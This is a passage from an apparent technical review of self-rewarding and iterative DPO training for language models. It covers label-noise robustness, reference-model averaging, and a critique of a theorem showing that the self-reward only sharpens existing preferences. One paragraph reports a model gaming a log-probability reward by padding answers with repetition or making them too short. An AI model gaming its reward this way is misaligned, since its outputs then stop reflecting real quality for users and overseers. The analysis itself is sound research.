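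Zhu and colleagues' self-judging policy was much less robust. After 15% of its correct verdicts were flipped in a single round, its quality ended 13.3 points below where it started. The percentages aren't directly comparable, because the two experiments use different tasks, models and measures, and Llama-3.1-8B's own verdicts contained errors before any were flipped. But UltraRM's verdicts did not get worse as the policy trained, and Fu and Xue's policy was still slightly ahead after three rounds with 30% of its labels flipped.

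Even with an outside labeller, errors can build up through the reference model. In iterative DPO, the policy from one round becomes the reference for the next, so a bad update also shifts the next round's baseline. Fu and Xue instead use a weighted average of all the policies so far as the reference. This raised the third-round win rate from 59.7% to 68.4% with 10% of labels flipped, from 53.2% to 58.9% with 30% flipped, and from 63.9% to 70.8% with none flipped. Much of the benefit is therefore unrelated to label noise.

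Finding and reversing all the flipped labels is rarely possible. Luo and colleagues prove that doing so reliably with one label per pair requires true score gaps of order $\log n$ for $n$ pairs. For 20,000 pairs, $\log n$ is about 10, and a labeller who followed the Bradley-Terry formula would misorder a pair with that gap only once in about 20,000 attempts. Most pairs have much smaller gaps. Luo and colleagues' correction method also relies on most labels being right, which a self-labelling loop can't assume once its judge has started to deteriorate.

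### A theorem about repeated self-rewarding

A theoretical result from early 2026 seems to point the other way. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, argue that repeated self-rewarding overcomes a poor starting model. They measure how poor the start is with a condition number,

$$\kappa_t=\mathbb{E}_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi_t(y_t^*(x)\mid x)}\right],$$

where $y_t^*(x)$ is the policy's most likely response to prompt $x$ after $t$ rounds. If that response has a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, $\kappa_t$ is 2. If it is 100 tokens long and each token has a probability of 0.9, $\kappa_t$ is about 38,000. A large value means that the policy spreads its probability over many responses.

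In the hardest cases, one round with $n$ training examples leaves the policy giving its favourite response a probability of at most 0.5 on a share of prompts of at least order $\sqrt{\kappa_0/n}$. After $T$ rounds, the bound is

$$\Pr_x\big[\pi_T(y_T^*(x)\mid x)\le 1-\delta\big]\;\lesssim\;\frac{A+B_T}{\gamma\delta\sqrt n},\qquad A=c^{-1/2},\qquad B_T=\kappa_0^{1/2}\,\big(1+\sqrt{nc}\big)^{-(T-1)/2}.$$

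Here $\delta$ sets how close to certainty the policy must get, $c$ is the lowest probability that any policy in the run assigns to its most likely response, and $\gamma$ is the smallest gap in log-probability between the most likely response and the second most likely. Both results omit constants, logarithmic factors and the size of the model class. The bound shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt n$, and $B_T$, the only term containing $\kappa_0$, decays exponentially with the number of rounds. Fu and colleagues conclude that the quality of the starting model soon stops mattering.

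But the theorem's measure of success never mentions whether the favourite response is any good. The reward is the policy's own log-probability, $r_t(x,y)=\log\pi_t(y\mid x)$, so a response scores well because the policy was already likely to write it. Putting this reward into the closed form behind DPO, with the current policy as the reference, gives

$$\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)\propto\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\log\pi_t(y\mid x)/\beta}=\pi_t(y\mid x)^{1+1/\beta}.$$

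Suppose a policy gives one answer with probability 0.60 and another with 0.40, and let $\beta$ be 1. Each round squares the odds, so the first answer's probability rises to 0.69, then 0.84, then 0.96. The calculation is the same whether that answer is right or wrong. The policy that answered "1" to nearly every question would rate very well if judged only by how concentrated its answers are.

The guarantee therefore concerns internal consistency, not agreement with people or with the truth. Fu and colleagues write that the early rounds do not aim to fit an outside preference. The theorem and the collapse don't contradict each other, because the poor start is an unsure policy in Fu and colleagues' work and a policy with wrong verdicts in Zhu and colleagues'. The theorem doesn't cover a policy that judges its answers through a prompt, as in Yuan and colleagues' loop.

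He and colleagues tested nearly the same reward, the log-probability averaged over tokens, by training Qwen3-1.7B-Base on 25 mathematics problems one at a time. In only three cases, training changed whether the model's most likely answer was correct. In the other 22, it strengthened the model's initial preference, whether right or wrong. In longer training on many problems, this reward led the model to pad its answers with repetition, while rewarding the probability of the whole response made answers too short. The theorem assumes that all responses have the same length, which rules out both ways of gaming the reward.

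Fu and colleagues conclude more from the bound than it supports, even as a statement about consistency. Their definition of $c$ includes the starting policy, so $\kappa_0$ cannot exceed $1/c$, and $B_T$ cannot exceed $A$. If $c$ is 0.01, $A$ is 10 and $B_T$ is at most 10. Further rounds can therefore at most halve the bound, and a starting policy with very low confidence still makes the bound large because it makes $c$ small.

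A bound on error measured against the truth contains a term that more data can't remove. Wang and colleagues prove such a bound for majority votes between two possible answers, where the term is the share of prompts on which the policy's most likely answer is wrong.
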